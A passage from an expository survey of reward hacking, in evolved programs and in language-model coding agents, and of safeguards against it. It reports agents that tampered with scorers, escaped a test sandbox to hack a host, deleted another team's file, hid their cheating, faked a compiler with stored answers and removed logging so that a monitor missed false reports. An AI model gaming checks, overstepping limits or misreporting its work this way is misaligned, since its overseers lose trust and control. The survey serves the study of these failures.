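Better tests did not help GenProg find correct patches. Qi and colleagues corrected the faulty checks, added tests that exposed each wrong patch, and repeated the runs that had produced wrong patches. GenProg produced 13 new patches for two of the defects, all of them wrong. After the researchers added tests for these as well, GenProg produced no patches.

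This qualifies Weimer's report that extra tests led to better repairs. Tests can reject a wrong program, but the system must still be able to find a right one. Qi and colleagues suggest that many correct patches required changes GenProg could not make. The score also gave little guidance, because most of the faulty programs failed only one test. With 100 tests, the original program scored 99 and a complete repair scored 100, so there was no intermediate score to show that a candidate was getting closer.

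The study covers only three older systems and mostly one set of programs, and 36 of the 105 "defects" were really deliberate changes to what a program did. But its judgements of correctness are fairly secure, because the researchers had a test that exposed the fault in each patch they called incorrect, and their verdicts agreed with the developers' own repairs.

### Cheating by language-model agents

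Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning rather than evolving them, and because this method rewards results, it can reward a way around the task. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news article, mentions an August 2026 Anthropic study in which models that learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in more serious ways. It also describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to a cybersecurity test.

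The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, using 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). The table shows the share of runs in which each agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios, for eight of the 20 models.

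| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. For example, an agent that had to free space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. Like GenProg, the agent achieved the stated goal by deleting something that somebody needed.

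Unlike the anecdotes, these rates have a known denominator, and the differences between models are too large to dismiss. However, the rates cover only 25 particular scenarios. The UK's AI Security Institute examined its own tests of what models can do, and its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of them. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, adds that most of the five models the institute tested on cybersecurity tasks would not admit it when asked.

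Estimates of cheating also depend on how carefully someone looks. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) contrasts an earlier audit by NIST, the US standards agency, with a new study of 22 models on cybersecurity tasks. NIST found cheating in 0.3 per cent of its logs from the Cybench benchmark. In the new study, 37.1 per cent of successful attempts involved cheating, such as looking up published solutions.

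Those two figures have different denominators, because the logs include failures. The models in the new study passed 41.5 per cent of attempts on average, but only 26.1 per cent without cheating, so about 15 per cent of all attempts passed by cheating. That is still about 50 times NIST's figure. NIST warns that its numbers come from a detection tool that may miss some cases.

A more recent collection, *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from the site Reward Hacking in the Wild, gathers 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. An automatic classifier labelled 217 of them, or 6 per cent, as reward hacking. The site describes them as reports, not verified events. The 6 per cent is a share of complaints, so, like the older stories, it doesn't show how often agents cheat.

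Agents built on the same model can cheat more or less often depending on what they have just seen. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six models. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated before seeing any teammate's work. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. The cheat spread among these agents by example, whereas evolved programs pass one on through reproduction.

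## Safeguards against loopholes and their limits

Most researchers in these cases closed one loophole after finding it, and several then found another. A safeguard chosen before the run can rule out a class of exploits, but each safeguard has drawbacks and none rules out every class.

### Step limits

A step limit caps the number of instructions a program may execute. The evaluator stops any program that reaches the cap and scores the run as a failure. Endless loops therefore get no credit, and the evaluator doesn't have to determine whether a program would ever finish, which is impossible in general (the halting problem).

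A cap on executed instructions can miss deadlocked programs and sleeping ones like GenProg's. A limit on elapsed time catches both, but a program that would pass on an idle computer may then fail on a busy one.

A limit on computation also rejects correct programs that are slow. One simple way to sort a list compares every item with every other, which takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons for n items, or 4,950 for 100 items and 19,900 for 200. Under a limit of 10,000 comparisons, this method passes a test with 100 items but fails one with 200, just as an endless loop would. Faster methods are usually more complicated, and evolution might have reached one by improving the slow method. Shorter test lists would let the slow program survive, but they would not show that it is too slow for long lists.

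A high step limit requires a lot of computation. Of 1,000 random programs of 10,000 instructions for T7, the minimal computer described earlier, about 990 never finish, and the other ten typically stop after about 100 steps. With a limit of 10,000 steps, the evaluator runs about 1,000 steps for the ten programs that finish and 9.9 million for the rest. A limit of 1,000 steps would reduce the total by nine-tenths and exclude few of the random programs that finish, but it would also exclude any later program that needed more than 1,000 steps.

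### Languages in which every program halts

A designer can prevent endless loops by choosing a language that cannot express them. Such languages usually allow only *bounded loops*, such as "repeat n times", where the computer fixes n when the loop starts and nothing inside the loop can change it. This rules out "repeat until the list is in order", because the list may never be in order. The language must also forbid other ways to repeat code endlessly, such as jumps back to earlier lines.

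Every program in such a language finishes. An innermost loop makes a fixed number of passes, each of finite length, so it ends. Each pass of the loop around it is therefore finite too, and the same reasoning extends outwards to the whole program.

However, no such language can express every computable function that always gives an answer. The proof resembles the one for the halting problem:

1. List all the programs in the language that take a whole number and return one, as P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on. A computer can produce this list by going through all possible texts in order of length and keeping the valid programs.
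2. Define a function d by d(n) = Pₙ(n) + 1. To calculate d(5), find the fifth program, run it on the number 5, and add 1 to the result.
3. This function is computable and always gives an answer, because every program on the list finishes.
4. Suppose the language had a program for d. It would be somewhere on the list, say at number 7. Then P₇(7) would equal d(7), which is P₇(7) + 1. No number equals itself plus one, so the language has no such program.

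The argument covers any language whose programs all halt, as long as a computer can recognize its valid programs. It also means that such a language cannot express its own interpreter, since adding 1 to the interpreter's output would give d. The restriction matters little for most everyday tasks, because bounded loops are enough for sorting and ordinary arithmetic.

A guarantee that every program will end does not ensure that it will end soon. A few lines of code can double the number 1 a hundred times and then count up to the result, about 1.3 × 10³⁰. At a billion numbers a second, the count would take about 40 trillion years. Evaluators therefore still need a step limit. Such a language is also unsuitable for a whole web server, because the server's main loop should never end. A person could, however, write that loop by hand and evolve only the code that answers each request.

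### Charges for run time

A step limit treats all runs below the cap alike, whereas a charge for run time makes every extra instruction cost something. Cicala and colleagues tested such a charge in their polynomial soup, where correct programs get more chances to interact and so to copy themselves. For a program that passed its test, they set

chance of interacting = 1 − C × k/512,

where k is the average number of instructions the program executed during the test, 512 is the step limit, and C sets the size of the charge. A program that failed had a chance of 0.3, however long it ran. With C at 0.3, a correct program that executed 100 instructions had a chance of about 0.94, and one that ran to the limit had a chance of 0.7. Programs could run to the limit and still pass because the system read the answer from a register, a small store in the processor, whether or not the program had stopped.

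The researchers ran 100 simulations at each of eight values of the charge C, from 0 to 0.7. Higher charges went with shorter runs (rank correlation −0.61 across all 800 simulations). Programs became faster mainly by evolving a halt instruction, which ended the run once they had the answer. The charge did not change the overall rate at which solutions emerged.

The formula never ranks a correct program below a wrong one. Even with the highest penalty, a correct program that runs to the limit has a chance of 0.3, the same as a program that fails. A larger penalty would have ranked some correct programs below failed ones. Penalising failed programs too would have favoured those that failed quickly, such as programs that do nothing.

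In a minority of simulations, some programs evolved to halt only under test conditions. The system put the polynomial's input, a number from 0 to 15, in register D during a test, and set D to zero when two programs interacted. Some programs checked D and halted only if it was not zero, which saved time on 15 of the 16 possible test inputs and still let them run and copy themselves during interactions. This behaviour became more common as the charge rose, with a rank correlation of 0.21.

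This adaptation did no harm here, because the researchers counted only time spent on the test against a program, and a program that halted before copying itself would have left no descendants. But the same adaptation would thwart a designer who wanted programs to run efficiently in use. One detectable difference between the test and everything else was enough for the programs to evolve different behavior during the test, as it was for the Avida organisms that stopped copying during Ofria's test.

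### An evaluator that candidates cannot change

Limits and charges work only if candidates cannot interfere with them. The simplest protection is to keep the tests and correct answers where candidates have no write permission, such as on another computer. This would have stopped the GenProg candidate that deleted the correct output files. Starting each candidate in a fresh copy of the test environment keeps one candidate's damage from affecting the others, but adds set-up time to every evaluation.

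AlphaEvolve, an evolutionary coding system from Google DeepMind, has this kind of protection. Language models propose changes to a Python program, and an evaluation function scores each version. The system cannot modify that function. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) studied 11 mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve for three months and found that reward hacking was still a frequent problem.

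One mathematician reported a program that defined its own kind of list with a new meaning of "length", which Python allows. If an evaluator awards a point for every item in such a list and counts the items by requesting the list's length, the candidate's own code supplies the count. That code can return a million for a list of three items, without any change to the evaluator's code. A safer evaluator would accept only plain numbers or text and do its own counting.

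Complete separation still does nothing about weak tests. The GenProg program that always returned an empty list did not need to change the evaluator.

### Random and held-out tests

If the tests never change, a program can pass by memorizing the answers or exploiting a pattern, as did the networks that alternated between eating and not eating. Drawing new inputs at random for each test prevents this, but random inputs often miss rare faults. A program that is wrong on 1 per cent of inputs has about a 37 per cent chance of passing 100 random tests. Random tests also make scores depend partly on luck, because some candidates get easier inputs than others.

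Held-out tests play no part in selection, so a program cannot gain an advantage by fitting them. They reveal degenerate solutions but do not prevent them. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used them to examine coding agents on 30 large programming tasks, from a reader for a common data format (about 1,500 lines of code) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000). The agents could see a written specification and tests that mostly checked one feature at a time. The held-out tests combined the same features. For a database, a visible test might join two tables or group some rows, while a held-out test did both in one query. Each task came with a reference program that passed both sets of tests.

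The agents, which ran models from late 2025 and early 2026, passed nearly all the visible tests, but their results on the held-out tests varied much more. The table shows three of their programs and one human-supervised compiler from outside the study.

| Program | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| C compiler that looked up stored answers | 97% | 0% |
| Genuine C compiler from the same run | 53% | 43% |
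| Database with features that did not work together | 100% | 35% |
| C compiler built under human supervision | 97.8% | 83.3% |

To make the first program, an agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. The agent's "compiler" only looked up answers in that table. The same run had already produced a real compiler of 7,900 lines, but the search kept the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests. Using a held-out test earlier would have shown that the search was discarding the better program.

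Zhao and colleagues call the difference between the two pass rates the "reward hacking gap", but the name is somewhat misleading. They found that deliberate exploits like the lookup table were rare. More often, an agent had built features that worked separately but not together, as in the database. Many of these programs were incomplete, so the gap overstates how often agents exploited the tests. It is still a good measure of how misleading the visible score can be.

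The gap was larger for bigger programs. Its 90th percentile, which only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Stronger models had smaller gaps, so newer models may well do better.

Showing the agents more demanding tests had mixed effects. When the researchers added visible tests that combined features, the gap on one database task fell from 35 points to 9. On the C compiler, the gap rose by 25 points, as the agent struggled to satisfy more tests with conflicting requirements for the same code. Like the extra tests for GenProg, the added tests helped only when the system could produce a correct program.

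An earlier study by the same group, reprinted with SpecBench, examined agents' attempts to improve existing code. Some tasks came from KernelBench, a benchmark of small programs for graphics chips. The visible score was the program's speed by itself, but the real task was to speed up the training of a complete neural network that used it. Other tasks came from ALE-Bench, which contains scheduling and packing problems. The agents could see their scores on a few cases, but the real task was to do well on the full set.

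In 73.8 per cent of the KernelBench optimizations and 46.8 per cent of the ALE-Bench optimizations, the visible score improved but performance on the real task did not. On KernelBench, the gap between the rates of visible and real success grew with longer searches, from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100.

The study counts all these cases as reward hacking, but some may be genuine improvements. If a small program accounts for 1 per cent of the time needed to train a network, making it twice as fast saves only 0.5 per cent overall. Normal variation in timing could hide a saving that small, and the study would then count the improvement as a hack.

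Held-out tests also lose their value if people use them to choose between candidates. Suppose 100 faulty programs each have a 5 per cent chance of passing a held-out set by luck. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4 per cent. Anyone who tests them all and keeps one that passes has used the held-out set for selection, and needs a new set to judge the result.

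### Tests that evolve against the programs

A designer can evolve test inputs that expose faults instead of relying on random ones. Hillis (1990) tried this on sorting networks in *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of steps, each of which compares the numbers in two positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. Any three numbers can be sorted by comparing the first position with the third, then the first with the second, and then the second with the third. With the list 3, 1, 2, the first comparison produces 2, 1, 3, the second produces 1, 2, 3, and the third changes nothing. Sorting networks contain no loops, so every candidate finishes.

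Hillis wanted to sort 16 numbers with as few comparisons as possible. In his first experiment, populations of 65,536 networks evolved for up to 5,000 generations. After the first few generations, almost all the viable networks passed most of the tests, so the tests hardly distinguished between them.

Hillis then added a second population of "parasites", each a group of 10 to 20 test inputs. A parasite earned a point for every input that the network at the same place on a grid failed to sort. When many networks shared a fault, inputs that exposed it spread, and the faulty networks lost their advantage. Because the surviving tests were hard, each network had to be tested on only a few of them per generation.

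| Source of the network for 16 numbers | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Bose and Nelson, 1962 | 65 |
| Batcher, and independently Floyd and Knuth, 1964 | 63 |
| Shapiro, 1969 | 62 |
| Green, 1969 | 60 |
| Evolution without evolving tests | 65 |
| Evolution with evolving tests | 61 |

With evolving tests, the best network came within one comparison of the best human design. That design is still the smallest known, according to Dobbelaere's list *Smallest and fastest sorting networks for a given number of inputs*. The list also gives a lower bound of 55 comparisons, so a smaller network may be possible. Hillis gave evolution considerable help by starting the networks with 32 comparisons that most of the best known designs share. He reports that runs with parasites were consistently better and faster, but gives only the best network from each method.

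Evolving tests can also go wrong in several ways. One is *cycling*, which *Substitution of the Fittest* (Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge, 2021) compares to an endless game of rock-paper-scissors. Suppose some sorting programs fail on lists with repeated numbers. Tests full of repeats spread, and programs that handle them take over. The tests then shift to very long lists. Once no test contains repeats, programs can lose the ability to handle them without penalty, and the tests later shift back to repeats. Both populations keep adapting, but the programs are no better overall. *Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security* (2020) calls the loss of an earlier ability "coevolutionary forgetting".

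The usual remedy is to keep old opponents and continue testing against them. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) did this for Core War, a game in which programs share a computer's memory and are written to crash one another. A language model proposed new programs, and each round evolved one to defeat all the earlier winners. Programs that evolved against a single opponent were brittle, and each defeated only about 28 per cent of a set of human-written programs. With more rounds, the winners became more general. However, the collection of opponents keeps growing, so each evaluation takes more computation.

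*Disengagement* happens when the tests become so hard that every program fails, or so easy that every program passes. All the programs then have the same score, and selection has nothing to work with. Cartlidge and Bullock, in *Learning lessons from the common cold*, proposed giving the highest reward to tests that are only moderately hard. A later version of the idea, which Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge describe, gives a test that defeats a share x of its opponents the fitness

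f(x) = 2x/v − x²/v²,

where v is a number between 0.5 and 1. If v is 1, the hardest test scores highest. If v is 0.5, a test that defeats half the programs gets the maximum of 1, while one that defeats them all gets 0. The tests therefore have no incentive to become impossible. In one of Cartlidge and Bullock's simple simulations, in which the parasites had a large built-in advantage, rewarding the hardest ones caused permanent disengagement almost at once. When the researchers rewarded moderate ones, the two populations stayed engaged in every run.

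Even a perfect arms race between programs and tests improves only the choice of test inputs. A person still supplies the rule for judging the output. If the rule for a sorting program checks only that no items are out of order, a program that always returns an empty list passes on every possible input, so no evolved test can expose it.

### Proof of total correctness

A proof of total correctness covers all inputs at once, and it rules out endless loops, crashes and answers that violate the specification.

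Sorting networks are a rare case in which testing can provide such a proof. As Hillis explains, a network that correctly sorts every sequence of zeros and ones will correctly sort any sequence. For 16 numbers there are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, such sequences, and a computer can try them all. Since a network always finishes, passing every test proves total correctness. The method soon becomes impractical for longer lists, because 64 numbers would require about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ tests.

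Other programs usually need a logical proof of correctness. This requirement is a poor guide for evolution because selection must distinguish a poor program from a slightly better one, and both fail if neither has a proof. Designers can instead evolve programs against ordinary tests and try to prove only the final candidates correct. The best candidate may still lack a proof, either because it is wrong or because nobody can find one.

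A proof also depends entirely on the specification. The program that always returns an empty list is totally correct if the specification requires only that nothing be out of order. That omission is easy to fix, but others are harder to notice. For example, a specification for sorting customer records by surname may not require records with the same surname to stay in their original order. A program that shuffles those records would then also be totally correct.

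A proof can also miss a loophole if its specification makes wrong assumptions about the computer. For example, a proof about Feldt's aircraft brakes that treated forces as numbers with no maximum size would not have revealed that large forces rolled over to zero in the simulator.

### Review by people and models

A reviewer can notice a failure that no test or specification covers, as Krcah did by watching the "jumping" creatures, but the amount of material makes review difficult. According to Bäuerle and colleagues, a single AlphaEvolve run can generate tens of thousands of programs, many of them thousands of lines long. The mathematicians therefore judged results by looking at the mathematical objects the programs produced, pictures of those objects, and how the score had changed over time, and seldom by reading the code.

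AlphaEvolve's interface also includes a *critique agent*, a language model with a list of known exploits. It examines the problem description and evaluation function before a run starts, when a mistake is still easy to fix. Bäuerle and colleagues report that it was effective at identifying common exploits. Other exploits still appeared during the runs, and one mathematician said that when a run seemed to be going well, often "it was cheating". Users typically watched a short run, changed the evaluation function and started again. The 11 users created more than 2,300 experiments in three months.

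This is useful evidence about how experts work with such a system, but it does not show how much the critique agent helped, because the study did not compare runs with and without the agent. The researchers who ran the study also built the interface, and they acknowledge having limited evidence that tools like this one are effective. The participants had no strict limits on computing costs, so they could afford more failed attempts than most researchers.

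The earlier study by Zhao and colleagues did make this comparison, but for a different kind of review. At certain points in a search, the model read the history of its own changes and scores and judged whether it was exploiting the benchmark. If it decided that it was, the system added a warning about this to the model's later instructions. The table shows the share of optimizations that improved the visible score but not the real task.

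| When the model reviewed its work | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After each step, with a 10% chance | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After each step, with a 15% chance | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After each step, with a 20% chance | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviewing each new best score gave the best result on KernelBench and the worst on ALE-Bench. A 15 per cent chance of review helped on KernelBench, but 10 and 20 per cent did not, for no obvious reason. Some of these differences may be due to chance, especially on ALE-Bench, where the study used only ten problems. Self-critique may help in some settings, but designers cannot reliably tell from these results when to use it. The reviews also did not change the visible score, so the search continued to favour any exploit that the model failed to recognize or avoid.

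Human supervision can also miss faults. The SpecBench comparison includes a compiler of about 186,000 lines that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under continuous human supervision. It passed a well-known suite of more than 900 test programs and more than 97 per cent of SpecBench's held-out tests that combined features in valid programs. But it accepted many invalid programs that a compiler should reject, such as one that passes three numbers to a function that takes two. The suite its developers relied on contained only valid programs, so this fault never affected the score, and the supervision did not make up for the missing tests.

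### Whether a safeguard can work without a definition of failure

The safeguards cover different exploits, so designers usually need several of them.

| Safeguard | What it stops or reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Step limit | Endless loops, and with a limit on elapsed time also sleep and deadlock | Quick wrong answers and programs that do nothing |
| Language in which every program halts | Endless loops | Extremely long runs and wrong answers |
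| Charge for run time | Wasted time during the test | Wasted time outside the test |
| Evaluator that candidates cannot change | Deleted answers and altered scores | Weak tests and misleading data from the candidate |
| Random tests | Memorized answers and fixed patterns | Rare faults |
| Held-out tests | Programs that fit only the visible tests | Faults that neither set of tests covers |
| Evolving tests | Faults that appear only on unusual inputs | Flaws in the rule for judging outputs |
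| Proof of total correctness | Endless loops, crashes and answers that violate the specification | Mistakes and omissions in the specification |
| Review by people or models | Familiar exploits and results that look odd | New exploits and faults hidden in long programs |

Some of these safeguards depend on a judgment about the task even though they appear to need no knowledge of it. A step limit works the same way for a sorting program and a chess program, but whoever imposes it has decided that not finishing in time is a failure, which would be wrong for a web server. Whether crashing an opponent counts as a loophole also depends on the task. It was a loophole in the tic-tac-toe contest, but it is the object of the game in Core War.

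Of the safeguards, protecting the evaluator depends least on a definition of failure, because the same barrier can protect any scoring rule, and it protects a bad rule as effectively as a good one.

Another possibility is to compare programs with one another. If two programs for the same calculation give different answers, at least one is wrong, so the comparison can reveal errors without anyone knowing the right answer. When a task has several acceptable answers, a person still has to judge whether a difference matters. The method also misses any error that the programs share, such as when two sorting programs both return an empty list for every input.

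Every safeguard here therefore depends at some point on a person's decision about what counts as failure. A rule that a calculation must finish within a minute is easy to reuse, while a rule that a compiler must reject invalid programs applies to a single task and is easy to forget. People can make some of these decisions as failures appear. The mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve often recognized a failure only when they saw it and then changed the evaluation function to exclude it, but this works only while someone is examining the results.

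## Self-improving coding agents and who judges them

Some systems from 2025 and 2026 evolve *coding agents*, which are programs that write software, and run for days without anyone inspecting each candidate. A coding agent consists of a language model and the code around it, called a harness or scaffold, which contains the prompts, the model's tools and memory, and the rules for what it does next. An agent that can edit software can also edit its own harness, so one generation of agents can write the next.

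In *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) say a coding agent evolves only if it keeps a change to itself, reuses it in later work and performs better as a result. This excludes AlphaEvolve's search, which improves the programs it works on but not the agent. The four systems below all change an agent's harness and leave its language model unchanged. They differ mainly in how they decide which changes to keep.

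### Tests in place of proofs

The original Gödel machine would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was useful. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, consider such proofs impossible in practice and use coding tests instead. Their system starts with an archive that contains one simple agent, which can run shell commands and edit files. It then repeats five steps:

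1. It picks a parent from the archive. Agents with high test scores have better odds, and agents that already have many working children have worse ones, but no agent's chance falls to zero.
2. The parent examines the logs of its own test attempts and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. The parent writes that feature into a copy of its code, which becomes the child.
4. The system tests the child on ten coding tasks, and on more if it does well.
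5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The last step keeps lower-scoring agents that may lead to better ones, which a search for the highest score would discard. After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems to fix, had risen from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The language models stayed the same, so the gains came from changes to the harness, such as better editing tools and better handling of long inputs.

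Zhang and colleagues also ran two reduced versions, one in which the original agent made all the edits and one with no archive, so that each agent built only on the latest version. The full system beat both, which suggests that the agents became better at improving agents and that the archive helped.

People chose the tests, and the agents cannot change how the system picks parents or maintains the archive, but an agent's score can still depend on things it controls. In another experiment, the researchers tried to stop agents from falsely reporting that they had used a tool. A check detected these false reports using special markers in the agent's log. One agent scored well by removing the code that logged the markers, so the check found nothing even though the false reporting had not been fixed.

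The agent changed the logs that the scoring rule received, without changing the rule itself, much as Ring and Orseau's imaginary agents used the delusion box to change what they observed. A safer check would have recorded tool use directly, outside the agent's code.

### Evaluators that evolve with the agents

Tests can check code, but no program can reliably measure the quality of a research paper or a mathematical proof. A language model can judge these instead, but agents can then evolve to exploit its weaknesses. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a paper-writing agent that evolved against a fixed reviewer. By the end, the reviewer accepted all 75 of the agent's validation papers, so its decisions could no longer be used to select better agents.

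Their system, first released in June 2026 and later revised, therefore evolves the judges too. Each candidate is a folder of code that contains an agent for the task, such as a writer, an evaluator, such as a reviewer, and a further agent that edits all of it, including itself. The search runs in *epochs*:

1. The system freezes one evaluator, which scores every writer during the epoch.
2. Meanwhile, new evaluators evolve. The system scores them on an *anchor*, a fixed set of examples for which people or software tests have supplied the right answers.
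3. At the end of the epoch, the best new evaluator replaces the frozen one, but only if it has a higher score on the anchor.
4. If there is a replacement, the system erases every score that depended on the old evaluator, and the writers have to earn new ones.

Without the erasure, a writer could keep a high score from a lenient judge and outrank better writers that faced a strict one. All scores within an epoch come from the same standard.

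A new evaluator might also win by luck, so the system compares cautious estimates instead of raw success rates. For an evaluator with S right answers and F wrong ones, the estimate is the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution, which describes how good the evaluator might plausibly be. An evaluator that is right on 8 of 10 examples gets about 0.53, while one that is right on 80 of 100 gets about 0.73 because there is more evidence for the same success rate.

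For proofs, the anchor is a set of human grades for solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The first grader had only a brief instruction to assign one of four labels. Evolution turned this into a procedure in which the grader lists the steps a proof needs, checks whether the student has proved each one, and converts the result into a mark out of seven. A later edit made it give credit to valid proofs that differed from the reference solution. This rubric, which no human wrote, survived because its marks agreed with those of human graders.

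### A penalty for papers that fooled the last reviewer

An anchor of papers written by people may not expose a reviewer's weakness for papers written by machines. The reviewer that evolved under the fixed-evaluator method accepted machine-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human ones. Iacob and colleagues therefore collected the machine-written papers that each displaced reviewer had accepted, and rewarded its successors for rejecting them. The new score was

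Q = p₊/2 + p₋/4 + r/4,

where p₊ is the share of good papers in the anchor that the reviewer accepts, p₋ the share of bad ones that it rejects, and r the share of the collected papers that it rejects.

Suppose a lenient reviewer scores 0.95, 0.80 and 0.20 on these three measures, and a strict one scores 0.65, 0.95 and 0.90. On the anchor alone, which contains equal numbers of good and bad papers, the lenient reviewer scores higher overall, 0.875 to 0.80. With the collected papers included, the strict one scores higher, about 0.79 to 0.73. The researchers' change to the formula therefore reverses the choice of judge.

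The resulting reviewer accepted 29 to 31 per cent of the evolved writers' papers and 32 per cent of human ones, so it no longer favoured machines. However, people had accepted half of those human papers, and the reviewer agreed with human decisions 80 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for the more lenient reviewer. The formula also assumes that every collected paper deserved rejection, but no human reviewer read those papers. The similar acceptance rates therefore do not show that the reviewer's decisions are right.

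### How much the evolving judges helped

The table compares the best agents from this system with those from a similar search in which the evaluator never changed.

| Task | Evolving evaluators | Fixed evaluator | Final judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, long programming tasks | 82.1% solved | 75.0% solved | Software tests on 28 tasks |
| Polyglot | 71.7% solved | 69.9% solved | Software tests on 166 tasks |
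| Olympiad proofs | 4.33 out of 7 | 3.73 out of 7 | Three model graders, 20 problems |
| Research papers | 40.5% accepted | 21.8% accepted | Four model reviewers, 100 papers |

All four results favour the evolving evaluators, but the two with the most trustworthy judges are close, at 23 tasks against 21 on DeepSWE and 119 against 116 on Polyglot.

It is also doubtful that the evolved code reviewer produced the gain on DeepSWE. Every reviewer before the last accepted more than 80 per cent of the patches that failed the tests, so Iacob and colleagues conclude that these reviewers gave the search almost no signal. The best coder appeared after three of the 11 replacements, long before the one reviewer that could tell good patches from bad. Evolving the coder and reviewer together may have helped in another way, since 83 per cent of the accepted code changes either affected code they shared or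 changed both roles.

For proofs, one of the three final graders had evolved alongside the winning prover. Without that grader's marks, the prover averaged 4.03, about the same as a human-designed pipeline (4.08) and above the prover from the fixed-evaluator search (3.60). It earned full marks on 48.3 per cent of gradings, compared with 55.0 per cent for the human-designed pipeline. The evidence for the large difference in papers comes entirely from model reviewers.

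Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that the anchor limits what evolving judges can achieve. The judges drift if the anchor is poor, and even a good anchor confines them to the distinctions it contains. Progress beyond the anchor has to come from additional goals, such as the penalty for papers that fooled an earlier reviewer.

### Self-improvement without task scores

Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, go further and give up testing new agents on tasks during evolution. Their system, ELITE, runs for up to ten generations:

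1. A language model reads the current agent's code and a short history of earlier changes, then proposes seven improvements.
2. The agent builds each improvement into a separate copy of itself.
3. Fixed checks discard any copy that does not compile, cannot load its tools or changes files outside the permitted area.
4. The agent compares the remaining copies, chooses ideas that fit together and builds them into one new version.
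5. Stricter checks run this version through a few prepared scenarios. If it passes, it becomes the current agent. Otherwise the old one stays.

In one generation, a copy could report whether a shell command had failed, but it timed out when a command printed 100,000 lines. Another copy returned all the lines but did not report failures. The combined version returned all the lines and reported failures.

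The researchers compared ELITE with the Darwin Gödel Machine and a successor, the Huxley–Gödel Machine, which scores an agent partly by how well its descendants perform. All three started with the same agent and the same language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The table shows the percentage of tasks each system solved, averaged over three runs.

| | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Task tests during evolution |
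|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 60.0 | 64.0 | 64.0 | |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7 | 63.3 | 62.7 | 810 |
| Huxley–Gödel Machine | 88.3 | 65.3 | 64.7 | 800 |
| ELITE | 85.6 | 73.3 | 69.3 | 0 |

ELITE came close to its rivals on SWE-bench Pro, although they had an advantage there because they had selected their agents using the same 60 tasks. On the other two benchmarks, which no system had seen, ELITE improved on the initial agent and its rivals barely did. Zhou and colleagues warn that when related tasks both guide the changes and measure the result, adaptation to an evaluator can look like general progress.

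The contrast was weaker with another model, Qwen-3.7-Plus. ELITE again scored highest on the two unseen benchmarks, but the Huxley–Gödel Machine was about three points behind on each, and each rival was run only once.

### What replaces the score in ELITE

Two things replace the missing score. The first is a set of fixed checks written by people. When Ren and colleagues removed them, the final agents solved 59.4 per cent of the Pro tasks, slightly fewer than the starting agent. The checks include some familiar protections against degenerate programs. In one run, the checks rejected one combined version for using tools in the wrong order and another for exceeding a limit on calls.

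These checks establish that an agent works but don't measure how well. In the same run, two of the five accepted changes lowered the agent's score on the Pro tasks. Nothing in the loop could detect this, and the researchers found out only by testing the agents afterwards.

**The model's judgement** is the other substitute. ELITE compares the copies and acts on the result, so it meets the test for a written standard, which Tierra's memory limit failed. People also wrote ELITE's instructions, under which the model looks for "the strongest compatible capability improvements" and rejects ideas that are redundant, incomplete or in conflict. Ren and colleagues stress that the model does not score each copy or pick an overall winner, but it still has to decide which ideas would make a better coding agent. This is an objective expressed in words, and most of its content comes from the model's training.

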